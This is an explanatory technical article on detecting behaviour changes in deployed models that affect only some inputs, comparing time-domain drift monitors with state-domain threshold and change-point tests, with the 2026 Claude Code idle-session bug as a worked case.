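# Detecting a Deployed Model's Behaviour Change When It Affects Only Some Inputs: State-Domain Change-Point Tests and Monitoring over Time

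## What it means for a model to change on some inputs only

A deployed machine-learning model does not stay fixed. Its operator may retrain it, edit the instructions that accompany every request, or alter the software around it, and any of these can change what users get back. Operators therefore monitor their models, usually by tracking an average over time, such as an error rate or a refusal rate. Statisticians have a large stock of change-point tests for deciding whether such a series has shifted. The difficulty comes when the shift affects only one kind of input, say very long prompts or questions in one language. The average may then barely move, although the people who send that kind of input get plainly different results. ("Model" here covers the whole system that a user meets, surrounding software included.)

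Anthropic described a change of this kind in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026). Claude Code, its coding tool, normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so that later turns can draw on the reasons for past edits and commands. On 26 March, Anthropic shipped a change meant to make sessions that had been idle for over an hour faster to resume by clearing the old reasoning once. According to Anthropic, a bug instead cleared it on every turn for the rest of the session, so each request kept only the most recent block of reasoning. If a user sent a message while the model was partway through using a tool, even the reasoning from the current turn was lost. Users complained of forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

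The faulty code had passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests, automated verification and Anthropic's own daily use of the product. These checks missed the fault partly because it never occurs in a session without an hour-long pause. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to find. One affected only Anthropic's internal servers. The other changed how the tool displays reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tried the builds that customers had. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) adds that staff mostly worked on different builds. Anthropic needed over a week to find and confirm the cause.

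Claude Code had two other faults that spring, one of which overlapped in time with the idle-session bug. Anthropic wrote that "each change affected a different slice of traffic on a different schedule", and that together they looked like "broad, inconsistent degradation". At first its staff had trouble distinguishing the complaints from the usual variation in user feedback.

Anthropic's account gives no figure for how much traffic the idle-session bug affected, and the share must have varied a great deal between users. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, had 11 such stale sessions open the day after the account appeared, and estimated spending more time prompting in stale sessions than in fresh ones. The bug affected most of the work of a user like that, but none of the work of someone who finishes every task in one sitting.

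### The model and its terms

Some notation makes the problem exact. Let Y_t be the *output score* for the request that arrives at time t: a number computed from the model's output, such as its length, or 1 for a refusal and 0 for an answer. Let X_t be the *state variable*, meaning the input itself or some feature of it that the analyst conditions on. For the Claude Code bug, a natural choice is the longest pause so far in the session. Then

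Y_t = m_t(X_t) + noise,

where the *conditional mean* m_t(x) is the average output score at time t among inputs with state x, and the noise averages zero at every state. The noise matters a good deal in practice, because a language model can refuse a prompt once and answer the same prompt a minute later.

*Regional drift* is a change in m_t(x) over time that occurs only for states in some region R:

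m_t(x) = m_0(x) + d(x), if x lies in R and t is later than τ;

m_t(x) = m_0(x), otherwise.

The date τ is the *change point*, and d(x) is the size of the change at state x. The *region share*, p, is the fraction of traffic whose state lies in R. An analyst estimates m_0 from a *baseline*, the record of the model's behaviour before the suspected change. In the Claude Code case, R contains every session with a pause of over an hour, τ is 26 March, and there is a second change point on 10 April, when d returns to zero. Treating the change as a sudden step at τ is a simplification, because many companies release updates to a few users at a time, so the change phases in over days.

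An analyst can condition only on what the logs contain. If the variable that determines whether a request is affected is missing from the monitor's data, it is a *hidden state*. A 2025 fault in how Anthropic routed requests to its servers is an example.

The average score over all traffic depends on both m_t and how often each kind of input arrives. If that mix stays constant, regional drift moves the average by p times the mean of d(x) over the affected requests. An *input-mix change* also alters the average, even though the model's response to each input stays the same, so someone who has only the average cannot tell it from a change in the model.

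Researchers on data streams have long drawn this distinction in work on concept drift. *Learning under Concept Drift* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) factors the joint distribution of inputs and labels into the distribution of inputs, P(X), and the distribution of labels given inputs, P(y|X). A change in P(X) alone is "virtual" drift, which corresponds to an input-mix change, and a change in P(y|X) is "actual" drift. *A comprehensive analysis of concept drift locality in data streams* (2023) points out that even virtual drift is worth detecting, because an operator who overlooks it will react to false alarms and make unnecessary adaptations. In most of this literature, the model is fixed, y is the correct answer, and the rule linking y to x has changed. The same algebra applies to a deployed language model, but there Y is often computed from the model's own output, and the suspected cause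 of the change is an update to the model.

Pyeon, Cacciarelli and Paynabar (2025), in *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity*, contrast global drift, which affects the whole input space uniformly, with localized drift, such as a fault in one machine or a shift in the behaviour of some customers. A detector for localized drift has to establish where the relationship between inputs and outputs changed as well as when. *Change Detection for Local Explainability in Evolving Data Streams* (2022) notes that local drift is often harder to detect, and *Cluster-Specific Localized Drift Detection for Efficient Batch Model Adaptation* (2026) explains that regional patterns may be "diluted within global error statistics". In the 2026 study, a separate detector ran in each region of the feature space. The detectors in stable regions stayed quiet while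 those in drifting regions reset repeatedly.

### False alarms and power

A statistical test starts from a *null hypothesis*, for instance that nothing has changed. The analyst computes a *test statistic* from the data and raises an alarm if it exceeds a threshold. The *false-alarm rate*, or type I error rate, is the probability of an alarm when the null hypothesis is true; 5% is a common target. *Power* is the probability of an alarm when a change of a given size has happened. A higher threshold lowers both, so each is hard to interpret without the other.

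*State-Domain Change Point Detection for Nonlinear Time Series Regression* (Cui, Yang and Zhou, 2019) presents a test for a break along the state and tries it on simulated series of 800 observations. With no break present and a target false-alarm rate of 5%, the test gave a false alarm in 4.0% to 6.5% of runs, depending on which of eight settings generated the data. In a separate experiment with breaks of various sizes, the test detected a break about a third as large as the standard deviation of the noise in 26% of runs, and one about five times larger in 91%.

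Those rates apply to one test on one set of data. A monitor that runs an independent 5% test every day on a model that never changes will raise about 18 false alarms a year. If it splits its traffic into 20 kinds of input and tests each separately at the 5% level, it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm on any given day, assuming the tests are independent. So the more regions an analyst checks for drift, the higher the threshold must be in each to keep the overall false-alarm rate from rising.

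### Three questions that are easy to confuse

If the output score is refusals and the state variable is prompt length, the two can be strongly linked even when the model has not been updated. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) asked language models about increasingly large portions of a fictional corpus. Refusals rose from 0% to between 79% and 90% as the text approached the maximum length a given model could handle.

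The figures below are invented. They show a model before and after an update that makes it respond more cautiously to moderately long prompts. Prompt length is measured in tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

| Prompt length | Share of requests | Refusal rate before | Refusal rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50,000 tokens | 90% | 2% | 2% |
| 50,000 to 100,000 tokens | 4% | 2% | 12% |
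| Over 100,000 tokens | 6% | 40% | 40% |

*Time-domain monitoring* tests whether a stream of scores, ordered by time and pooled over inputs, has shifted. Here the average refusal rate rose only from 4.28% to 4.68% of requests, because the update raised refusals by 10 percentage points in a region that makes up 4% of requests. Detecting a difference this small takes a lot of data, and doing so would not identify the cause. If there had been no update, but prompts over 100,000 tokens had grown from 6% to 8% of traffic at the expense of the shortest ones, the average would have risen to 5.04%, an increase almost twice as large as the one the update caused. An average can also hide a change completely. If the update had cut refusals of the longest prompts from 40% to 33.3% while raising them in the middle band, the average would have stayed at 4.28%.

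A *jump test* looks for a discontinuity in the output's conditional mean as the state varies. After the update, the output jumps at 50,000 tokens and at 100,000. Only the jump at 50,000 is new, but the data from after the update can't show that on their own. A jump may also be there by design. Even if the March change had worked as intended, Claude Code would have treated sessions differently on either side of a one-hour pause.

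Regional drift also doesn't have to create a jump. Suppose the extra refusals had risen gradually with prompt length, from zero at 50,000 tokens to 20 points at 75,000, then fallen gradually back to zero at 100,000. If prompts were spread evenly over that range, just as many users would have met a refusal, and the only jump before or after the update would have been the old one at 100,000 tokens.

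*Has the output at a given state changed over time?* In the middle band, it has changed from 2% to 12%. Detecting regional drift means answering this question, the only one of these questions whose answer separates a change in the model from a change in the mix of prompts. It requires comparing values along a row of the table, whereas a jump test compares values down a column, and time-domain monitoring uses only the weighted average at the foot of each column. Comparing along a row requires a baseline for prompts of the same length and enough recent prompts of that length.

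A similar comparison exists for refusals by topic. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) asked several models to repeat the text of the same 3,121 Wikipedia pages, covering 421 topics, every two weeks. Overall refusal rates were low, between 1.2% and 3.9% depending on the model, but in August 2025 OpenAI's GPT-4.1 began refusing substantially more of the content related to Israel. The pages were frozen versions, so a change in the mix of inputs cannot explain the rise. That month the researchers also began retrying with a shortened text whenever a model cited length as its reason for refusing, but a retry can only lower the refusal count. They treat the rise as something to investigate further and do not settle on a cause.

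In GPT-4.1's first run, 103 of its 166 refusals cited the length of the text. Some of the shortened texts were then refused for the same stated reason, while many longer ones were accepted, and Dai and colleagues doubt that length was the real reason. An analyst who took those replies at face value and conditioned on length might be using the wrong state variable.

### Where "time domain" and "state domain" come from

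Both terms belong to the analysis of nonlinear time series, where the data are usually one long sequence of measurements such as daily prices. Cui and colleagues set out two ways to model such a sequence, with labels that follow Fan and Yao's 2003 textbook on the subject. A time-domain regression,

X_i = f(i/n) + noise,

treats each of the n values as a function of its date. A state-domain regression,

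X_i = μ(X_{i−1}) + noise,

treats each value as a function of the one before it, whenever that was. The word "state" comes from the state-space models of control theory, which describe how a system moves from one state to the next. The state domain is then simply the space whose axes are the state variables.

*Dynamic Integration of Time- and State-domain Methods for Volatility Estimation* (Fan, Fan and Jiang) gives an example. On 4 January 1991 the yield on three-month US Treasury bills was 6.47%, and an analyst wants to know how much it tends to vary from week to week. A time-domain estimate uses the previous 52 weeks, while a state-domain estimate uses every week since 1954 in which the yield was within a quarter of a percentage point of 6.47%. On a chart of yields against dates, the first set of weeks is a vertical strip and the second is a horizontal one. The two sets hardly overlap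 because, apart from the three weeks just before that January, the yield had last been in that range in the summer of 1988.

A break in the time domain occurs at a date, while a break in the state domain occurs at a level of some observed variable. In the threshold models that Tong and Lim introduced in 1980, for example, a series switches from one pattern of behaviour to another whenever an observed variable crosses an unknown value. Economists have used such models because expansions and contractions do not always follow the same dynamics. Cui and colleagues knew of no earlier method for detecting breaks in a state-domain regression without assuming a particular formula for the regression. Their state is a past value of the series itself. The refusal example instead uses a property of the prompt, which their paper does not do.

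The horizontal strip is useful only if a yield of 6.47% meant the same thing in 1988 as in 1991. *A selective overview of nonparametric methods in financial econometrics* states that state-domain smoothing relies on "structural invariability", meaning that the relationship holds throughout the record. Regional drift violates this condition. If an analyst pooled equal amounts of data from before and after the update in the refusal example, prompts of 50,000 to 100,000 tokens would show a refusal rate of 7%, which the model never had, and the new jump at 50,000 tokens would appear half its real size.

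## What monitoring over time sees when few inputs are affected

Time-domain monitoring needs only an output score from each request and the request's place in the order of arrival. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that operators of deployed language models should monitor them this way. The analyst combines the scores so far into a single statistic and raises an alarm the first time it exceeds a threshold. Xie's article is a proposal and contains no experiments. It lists several things that can drift after deployment, including the mix of prompts, the model, the tools it uses and the refusal policy, all of which affect the same stream of scores. Xie adds that the score could be the error rate of one subgroup, though the analyst must first choose which subgroup to track.

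### From a stream of scores to an alarm

One standard method is the CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. The analyst first standardises each score by subtracting the baseline mean and dividing by the baseline standard deviation, which gives y_i. A running sum then starts at zero and follows the rule

C_i = max(0, C_{i−1} + y_i − k),

with an alarm when C_i exceeds a threshold h. The allowance k is usually half the shift that the analyst wants to detect. While the mean stays at its baseline, each step takes k off the sum on average, so the sum keeps dropping back to zero. Once the mean has risen by more than k, the sum tends to climb. A mirror-image sum detects falls.

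*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter on industrial quality control, works through an example with 15 measurements. The first seven come from a process with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5, and the mean is 1.3 standard deviations higher for the other eight. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, the CUSUM is 0.14 at the seventh measurement, 4.98 at the eleventh and 5.91 at the twelfth, where it triggers the alarm. A chart that checks each measurement separately against limits of three standard deviations gives no alarm for any of the 15. On average, this CUSUM takes 465 measurements to give a false alarm, 38 to detect a shift of half a standard deviation and about 10 to detect a shift of a whole one. The chart of separate measurements takes 155 and 44 to detect those two shifts, and is faster only when the shift is very large.

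A second approach compares two time windows. The analyst takes n scores from the baseline and the n most recent ones, and computes

z = (recent mean − baseline mean) / (σ√(2/n)),

where σ is the standard deviation of the scores. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, the alarm threshold is 1.96 in either direction. Short windows react quickly but give noisy averages, and long ones do the reverse. ADWIN ("adaptive windowing") avoids fixing the length in advance. As *A comprehensive analysis of concept drift locality in data streams* explains, ADWIN keeps one window of recent data, splits it into an older and a newer part, and signals drift if their averages differ by more than a threshold. The window grows during stable periods and shrinks after a drift.

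Error-rate detectors work on a stream of right and wrong answers. *Learning with Drift Detection*, by Gama, Medas and colleagues, introduced the best-known one, the drift detection method (DDM), in 2004. After i requests, DDM computes the error rate so far, e_i, and its standard deviation, s_i = √(e_i(1 − e_i)/i). It stores both values from the point where their sum was lowest. DDM issues a warning when e_i + s_i reaches the stored error rate plus two stored standard deviations, and declares a drift at three. The learning algorithm then builds a new model from the examples that arrived since the warning. Gama and colleagues tested DDM mostly on artificial data, and in several of their datasets the change reversed the correct answer for every input. Such a change is much easier to detect than one that affects 1% of inputs.

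### How a small region dilutes the change

How much easier follows from a short calculation. Let f(x) be the density of the state among incoming requests, and suppose that it stays constant. Before the change, the pooled mean is the integral of m_0(x)f(x) over all states. Afterwards it is the same integral plus a contribution from the region R, so the pooled mean moves by

Δ = ∫_R d(x) f(x) dx = p·d̄,

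where p is the region share and d̄ is the average shift among the affected requests. (If scores rise in one part of R and fall in another, d̄ can be zero.)

To detect a shift of Δ with 80% power, a two-sided 5% test that compares two windows needs

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² σ²/Δ² ≈ 15.7 σ²/Δ²

requests in each window. The 1.96 is the alarm threshold, and the 0.84 is the extra margin that raises the power from 50% to 80%.

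Suppose an update moves the scores of one request in 125 (p = 0.008) by one standard deviation. The pooled mean then moves by 0.008 standard deviations, and the test needs about 245,000 requests per window. An analyst who knew the affected region could discard all other requests and test for a shift of one standard deviation. That would take 16 affected requests per window, or about 1,960 requests of ordinary traffic. The pooled test therefore needs 1/p = 125 times as much traffic. Halving p would quadruple the traffic the pooled test needs, but only double the traffic needed by the analyst who knows the region. An analyst who has to search for the region needs an amount somewhere in between, because searching requires a higher threshold.

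At 10,000 requests a day, the pooled test would need almost 25 days of data after the change, and the regional test would need less than five hours. The idle-session bug in Claude Code lasted 15 days.

These figures come from the standard formula for comparing two means, and they assume that scores are independent and vary equally inside and outside the region. Real traffic breaks both assumptions to some extent. For instance, requests from one conversation resemble each other, so an analyst needs more requests. In the refusal example, where an update raised refusals from 2% to 12% in a band with 4% of requests, the same method gives about 42,000 requests per window for the pooled test and 2,500 for an analyst who knows the band. The ratio is 17 instead of 25 because the refusal indicator varies more inside that band than in the pooled data.

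A CUSUM suffers from the same dilution. With k = 0.5, a rise of 0.008 standard deviations in the mean still leaves the sum losing 0.492 per request on average, so alarms are almost as rare as before the update. An analyst can tune the CUSUM to the smaller shift by setting k = 0.004, but must then wait much longer. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), a survey of the field, explains that the trade-off between delay and false alarms depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different the scores' distributions are before and after the change. For normally distributed scores whose mean moves by Δ, it equals Δ²/(2σ²). When false alarms are very rare, the expected delay of a well-tuned CUSUM is roughly

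ln(A) / (Δ²/(2σ²)),

where A is the average time to a false alarm. Substituting Δ = p·d̄ shows that the pooled delay grows as 1/p². If the CUSUM runs only on requests from the region, the divergence per request does not depend on p, but a useful request arrives only once in every 1/p, so the delay grows as 1/p. The ratio between the two is again about 1/p.

A CUSUM can detect a change very quickly when the change affects everything that follows it. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies one within a single answer to find where a language model starts making things up. Among the onsets it caught, a CUSUM with a learned statistic raised the alarm 11 to 13 tokens after the fabrication began, compared with 31 for a simpler token-by-token detector with the same false-alarm rate. The theoretical minimum delay was about 1.3 tokens.

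DDM is also slow to detect a change after a long run, because it averages the error rate over all requests since the last reset. Suppose a model has made errors on 10% of its first 100,000 requests, and an update then raises the error rate to 60% in a region with 0.8% of the traffic. The error rate on new requests is now 10.4%, but the running average still includes the old requests and rises slowly. Ignoring noise, DDM needs about 123,000 more requests to reach its drift level. By then, the model has answered nearly 1,000 requests in the region, about 60% of them wrongly.

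### What happened when researchers shrank the subgroup

Giobergia, Pastor and colleagues (2024) measured the effect in *A Synthetic Benchmark to Explore Limitations of Localized Drift Detections*. Their data imitate loan applications, with attributes like salary, age and house value, and a fixed rule decides whether each loan is approved. In each experiment with drift, they picked a random subgroup, such as applicants in a certain range of ages and salaries, and gradually switched it to a different rule while everyone else stayed under the old one. The subgroups ranged from 1% to 100% of the data.

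For each subgroup size, Giobergia and colleagues ran 100 experiments, half of them without drift. A small decision tree, trained on 10,000 records from before the change, made predictions for 200 batches of 1,000 records. In the experiments with drift, the change was centred on the hundredth batch and was 100 batches wide. Four detectors monitored the tree's errors: DDM, a variant called EDDM that tracks the distance between errors, and HDDM and FHDDM, which use a mathematical bound on how far an average can stray by chance. Each detector's settings were tuned on the benchmark itself, which should have made the detectors look better than they are.

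All four detectors were close to perfect once the subgroup made up about 10% of the data, but none gave satisfactory results below that. The false-alarm rate hardly depended on the subgroup's size, so the errors at small sizes were almost all missed drifts. DDM began to improve at smaller sizes than the others, and EDDM needed the largest subgroups. In one illustration, accuracy on a subgroup with 2% of the data fell to zero while overall accuracy fell by about 2%.

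With more traffic, the smallest detectable region shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the window length, so 10% is not a general limit. A plain comparison of two windows needs about 6,500 records in each to detect a rise in a model's error rate from 20% to 22%, and the benchmark supplied 200,000 records per experiment. A drift as severe as the one in the illustration should therefore have been detectable, at least by a test that compares the early batches with the late ones. But many of the drifts were probably milder, since two approval rules can agree about most of the applicants in a subgroup. The change was also gradual, which makes it hard to detect with a method that uses a running average.

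A newer comparison, *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026), supports the view that a lot depends on the detector. Farran ran eight detectors on 10,000 simulated streams, each with 2,500 records before the change and 2,500 after it. In one scenario the change was global and abrupt, and in another it began in part of the input space and spread in three steps.

| Detector | False alarms | Global change detected | Average delay | Local change detected | Average delay |
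|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | 0.9% | 99.1% | 27 records | 99.1% | 115 records |
| PITMonitor | 3.8% | 96.2% | 77 | 96.2% | 1,919 |
| HDDM_A | 6.0% | 94.0% | 60 | 52.5% | 2,032 |
| DDM | 9.2% | 90.8% | 405 | 22.0% | 2,050 |

PITMonitor is Farran's own method, and HDDM_A is a version of HDDM. Each detector stopped at its first alarm, so a run with an early false alarm could not count as a detection. ADWIN and PITMonitor found the change, whether local or not, in every run where they had not already raised a false alarm, but PITMonitor took 25 times as long when the change was local. Farran explains that the early stages of a local change distort PITMonitor's statistic only weakly, so the alarm often comes only in the later stages. The other four detectors gave false alarms in around 90% or more of runs at their default settings.

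The comparison is a little unfair to DDM and HDDM_A. Both need a yes-or-no error signal, so Farran recorded only whether each error was above or below the median, which discards information. The affected region is also larger than in the lower half of the 2024 benchmark, at least by the end. A benchmark by Kentaro Oda shows that ADWIN's excellent result does not carry over to every stream.

### Alarms when the model has not changed

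An operator with millions of requests a day can collect 245,000 of them within hours, but dilution is still a problem because other changes also move the average by 0.008 standard deviations. In the refusal example, a one-percentage-point increase in the share of very long prompts would have raised the overall refusal rate about as much as the update did. More data makes the test more sensitive to both, so to catch the update, the analyst has to accept alarms for ordinary fluctuations in who is using the service.

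*What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) tested change detectors on streams of 20,000 records. Halfway through, the rule linking inputs to correct answers changed in some streams, only the inputs changed in others, and nothing changed in the rest. Detectors that monitor errors, including ADWIN, DDM and the CUSUM-like Page–Hinkley test, raised alarms on the streams where only the inputs had changed. A model can make more errors on such a stream because it now receives more of the inputs it handles badly.

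Tuning did not solve the problem. Oda tried to calibrate each detector on streams without any change until it gave no false alarms. DDM gave some at every setting. Page–Hinkley reached zero, but only at a threshold so high that it missed every change in one family of streams. ADWIN missed 60% of the changes in that family. The change there was modest, with a model that never adapted averaging 86.7% accuracy, against 92.3% for one retrained at the right moment. All the detectors that could be calibrated still raised alarms when only the inputs changed. An operator who retrained in response would have used 2,000 labelled examples to gain 0.2 percentage points of accuracy.

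Oda's alternative tries to distinguish the two kinds of change. It trains one classifier to predict from the inputs alone whether a record comes from the reference window or the recent one, and another to predict the same thing from inputs and outputs together. If adding the outputs doesn't improve the predictions, the relationship between inputs and outputs has not detectably changed, however far the inputs have moved. If the two windows barely overlap, the method reports that they cannot be compared. It gave no false alarms and missed no changes in the benchmark, with delays of 500 to 1,650 records, although 40 runs are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of several per cent. The benchmark did not include changes confined to small regions of the input space. When the input mix is stable, the method's measure of change is an average over all inputs, so a change affecting 0.8% of them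 contributes only 0.8% as much as the same change affecting all of them.

Some operators monitor the inputs instead, because collecting them takes no extra work, while checking whether an answer was right may require a human reviewer. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (Cao, 2026) gives a good reason not to treat an input shift as evidence of harm. A model trained on Californian census-survey data to predict people's income had an error rate of 17.1% in California. The inputs from Washington, DC and from South Dakota differed from California's by comparable amounts, but the error rate was 14.9% in DC and 27.8% in South Dakota.

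Cao therefore uses input shifts only to decide when to request labels, and bases every alarm on the labels. This works well if harmful changes come with a shift in the inputs. When the shift is harmless, the rule requests too many labels. In DC, it requested more than 99% of them, although its budget was 1% or less. When errors rose and the inputs stayed the same, the rule was nearly useless. On a second task, with a budget of 0.2%, it raised no alarm within 200,000 rounds in any of 500 runs. A rule that timed its requests using the labels it had already received failed to raise an alarm in only 2 runs.

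An update to a deployed model is a change of that last kind, because it alters the answers while users keep sending the same prompts, at least at first. A monitor of inputs therefore has no change to detect. If the score requires a label, a limited labelling budget further multiplies the number of requests needed. With labels for a random 1% of requests, the analyst in the earlier example who knows the region would need about 196,000 requests per window instead of 1,960, and the pooled test would need 24.5 million. Scores that a program can compute for every request, such as length or an automatically detected refusal, avoid this increase.

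### Monitoring with no end date

The two-window test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time it is run, so an analyst who repeats it daily should expect regular false alarms. ADWIN limits the false-alarm probability within each window, but Farran points out that the number of windows keeps growing. A CUSUM is better suited to repeated testing because its threshold sets the average time between false alarms. The textbook threshold of h = 5 gives one every 465 scores on average, so a service that scored 10,000 requests a day one by one would get about 21 a day and would need a much higher threshold.

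A newer family of methods treats monitoring as a betting game. In the version by Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, the bettor is an algorithm that, before each new observation, chooses a function it expects to take larger values after a change. The return r_t is the function's value on the new observation minus its average over a calibration set from before the change. The bettor's wealth follows

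M_t = (1 + M_{t−1})(1 + λ_t r_t),

where λ_t sets the size of the bet and the 1 is a fresh unit of stake at every step. If nothing has changed, the expected return is about zero whatever function the bettor picks, so wealth grows on average only by the stakes. An alarm sounds when wealth reaches 1/α. The average time to a false alarm is then at least 1/α observations, so α = 0.001 means at least 1,000. Strictly, the guarantee holds only as the calibration set becomes large, but 30 examples were enough in the experiments.

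The bettor may change the function at any time, using everything observed so far. This helps because a monitor with a fixed measure can detect only shifts that the measure reflects. A narrow measure is sensitive to the shift its designer expected but may miss others, while a broad one reacts weakly to many. Zhou and colleagues compared fixed and adaptive monitors on a set of restaurant reviews in which they raised the share mentioning ambiance from 52% to 88%. The adaptive monitors detected the change faster. The fastest used a language model to propose yes-or-no questions about the reviews, and the model soon proposed one about ambiance. One fixed monitor was slow even with a text description of the true shift, apparently because such a shift is hard to express as a direction in the numerical space that represents the texts.

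They also monitored clinical notes drafted by an AI scribe in a rheumatology department, around a known update to the model. The adaptive monitors were again substantially faster than the fixed ones. The questions the language model proposed also helped hospital staff interpret the alarm: after the update, clinicians less often had to restructure the notes or delete redundant material.

These results concern broad changes. The scribe update altered the structure of the notes in general, and the review experiment changed more than a third of the stream. Zhou and colleagues did not test a change confined to a small share of requests. In principle, an adaptive bettor could find the affected region and bet only on requests inside it, which would remove most of the dilution. The review shift and a similar one with bird photographs changed only the mix of inputs, so detecting them was a success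 in those experiments but would be a false alarm for someone asking whether the model had changed.

The guarantees also differ in strength. Farran's PITMonitor limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm to 5%, provided that the data before any change are stable. A guarantee about the average time to a false alarm is weaker, which Cao illustrates with an extreme monitor that nobody would deploy. With a label budget of 1%, it raises an alarm in the first round with 99% probability, and otherwise waits so long that the average time to a false alarm still meets the target. An operator should therefore also ask how likely a false alarm is in the first week or month.

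None of these guarantees helps if the baseline is already contaminated. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that, in a replay of language-model sessions, the best detector found 6.7% of the changes with its threshold calibrated to a 5% false-alarm rate, hardly more than chance would give. In a second experiment, which followed individual dialogues, the model's performance began to decline at the first turn, even in the dialogues meant to show normal behaviour. The detectors therefore had no stable period to use as a baseline.

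## Tests for a jump along the state variable

A jump test pairs each score with its state and checks whether the average score changes abruptly at some value of the state. Unlike a time-domain monitor, it doesn't use dates. Statisticians developed these tests for time series that behave differently at high and low levels, such as animal populations and industrial output.

### Threshold autoregression

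The simplest model of such a series is the threshold autoregression, which Howell Tong proposed in 1978 and developed with Lim in 1980. Tong (2010), in *Threshold Models in Time Series Analysis*, gives a two-regime version:

X_t = α + βX_{t−1} + noise, if X_{t−d} is at most r;

X_t = γ + δX_{t−1} + noise, if X_{t−d} is above r.

The delay d determines which past value is compared with the threshold r to select the regime. Within each regime, the series follows a linear rule.

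Suppose that d = 1 and r = 0.25, and that the next value averages 0.5(X_{t−1} + 1) in the lower regime and −0.5(X_{t−1} + 1) in the upper one. The next value then averages 0.6 after a value of 0.2, but −0.65 after a value of 0.3. The conditional mean jumps from 0.625 to −0.625 as the state passes 0.25. The series crosses this threshold repeatedly, so no date stands out when it is plotted against time.

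The switching variable can also come from outside the series. In one of Tong's examples, the output is the flow of a glacial river in Iceland, the state is the temperature, and the relationship between them bends at the temperature where ice melts. A deployed model is more like the river than the self-switching series, because its state is a property of the request. Tong's general model also allows an unobserved switching variable, but then an analyst cannot sort the data by it.

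A break along the state can look exactly like a break in time. Tong's retrospective *Threshold models in time series analysis* (2013) compares two models in which the series starts as random noise around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and later becomes the same noise around 10. The switch happens when the previous value reaches 3 in the first model, and on a fixed date in the second. Noise around 0 reaches 3 about once in 740 steps, and once the first series has moved to 10, it has practically no chance of falling below 3 again. A chart of either model therefore shows a single, permanent shift, and Tong considers it almost impossible to tell the models apart from one series. To do so, an analyst needs data that cross the threshold in both directions many times. Traffic to a deployed model usually provides this, since short and long prompts arrive every day.

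### Sorting by state instead of time

A break over time and a threshold in the state variable are both changes in a sequence, so an analyst can look for a threshold by sorting the data by the state variable instead of by time. Tong published Fortran code for this in 1983. Ruey Tsay, who according to Tong apparently rediscovered the idea, turned it into a widely used test in 1989 under the name "arranged autoregression".

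For a model with one lag, the analyst sorts the pairs (X_{t−1}, X_t) by their first member, from lowest to highest. Each pair stays intact, so sorting preserves the relationship between a value and its successor. The analyst then fits a straight line to the first few pairs, uses it to predict X_t in the next pair, and records the prediction error. The analyst adds that pair to the data and fits the line again, repeating these steps until no pairs remain.

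If one line describes the whole series, the prediction errors are just noise. If there is a threshold, the errors become systematic once the sorted data pass it. In the example above, a line fitted to the pairs below 0.25 predicts 0.65 after a value of 0.3, but the true average is −0.65, so the average error there is −1.3. The errors shrink as pairs from the upper regime are added to the fit and move the line towards them.

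To detect this pattern, the analyst standardises the m prediction errors e, regresses them on a constant and the state, and calls what remains u. The statistic is

F = [(Σe² − Σu²)/2] / [Σu²/(m − 2)].

F is large when the state helps to explain the errors. If the series is linear, F approximately follows the F distribution with 2 and m − 2 degrees of freedom, so the alarm threshold comes from a published table. The test doesn't require a value for r. Tsay also computed F for several candidate delays and chose the delay with the largest value. An analyst who isn't sure which property of a prompt matters could do the same with several state variables, but would have to raise the alarm threshold to allow for the number tried.

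Estima, an econometrics software publisher, says in its course material that the test is much quicker than a direct search for the best threshold but slightly less powerful. The direct search was adopted slowly, partly because of a problem with its null hypothesis.

### A threshold that does not exist under the null hypothesis

In the direct search, the analyst fits one line to all the data and records the sum of squared errors, S_1. For every candidate threshold r, the analyst also fits separate lines below and above r and records the combined sum, S_2(r). The statistic is

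F(r) = n(S_1 − S_2(r)) / S_2(r),

and the test uses its largest value over all candidates.

If r were known in advance, F(r) would approximately follow a chi-squared distribution, and the analyst could again use a table. But r is unknown, and if the series is linear, there is no true r and the largest F(r) reflects only noise. Searching over many thresholds raises the false-alarm rate, as running separate tests on many kinds of input does. The increase is smaller than for independent tests, because moving r slightly transfers only a few observations from one regime to the other, so the values of F(r) at neighbouring thresholds are strongly correlated. The true false-alarm rate depends on the strength of these correlations.

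*Testing for Threshold Autoregression* (Chan, 1990) described how, in large samples, the statistic behaves like the maximum of a random curve, with probabilities that come from a Gaussian process. The curve generally depends on unknown features of the data, so *Inference When a Nuisance Parameter Is Not Identified Under the Null Hypothesis* (Hansen, 1996) showed how to simulate the right distribution for each dataset.

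Hansen (1999) sets out the procedure in *Testing for Linearity*. The analyst keeps the observed states and replaces the outcomes with random draws from a normal distribution, which by construction contain no threshold. Running the full search on them gives one simulated value of the largest F(r) under the null hypothesis. After perhaps 2,000 repetitions, the p-value is the share of simulated values that exceed the real one. Each candidate regime must contain a minimum share of the data (Hansen uses 10%), because a line can fit a handful of points almost perfectly.

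Hansen applied the test to annual sunspot numbers and to the growth of US industrial production. The largest F was 70 in both cases, and none of the 2,000 simulated values reached it in either series. For sunspots, the 5% threshold from the chi-squared table would be about 21, but the simulated distribution lay well to the right of the chi-squared one.

That simulation assumed that the noise is equally variable at every state. When Hansen dropped this assumption by multiplying each random draw by the corresponding residual from the real data, the p-values rose from 0.000 to 0.030 for sunspots and 0.047 for industrial production. A second method, which also allowed for unequal variability but generated whole artificial series from the fitted linear model, gave 0.031 and 0.010, respectively. Both series still appear to have a threshold, but the evidence is much weaker than it first seemed.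 In the 1996 paper, Hansen found that a threshold effect another economist had reported in US output could be due to chance.

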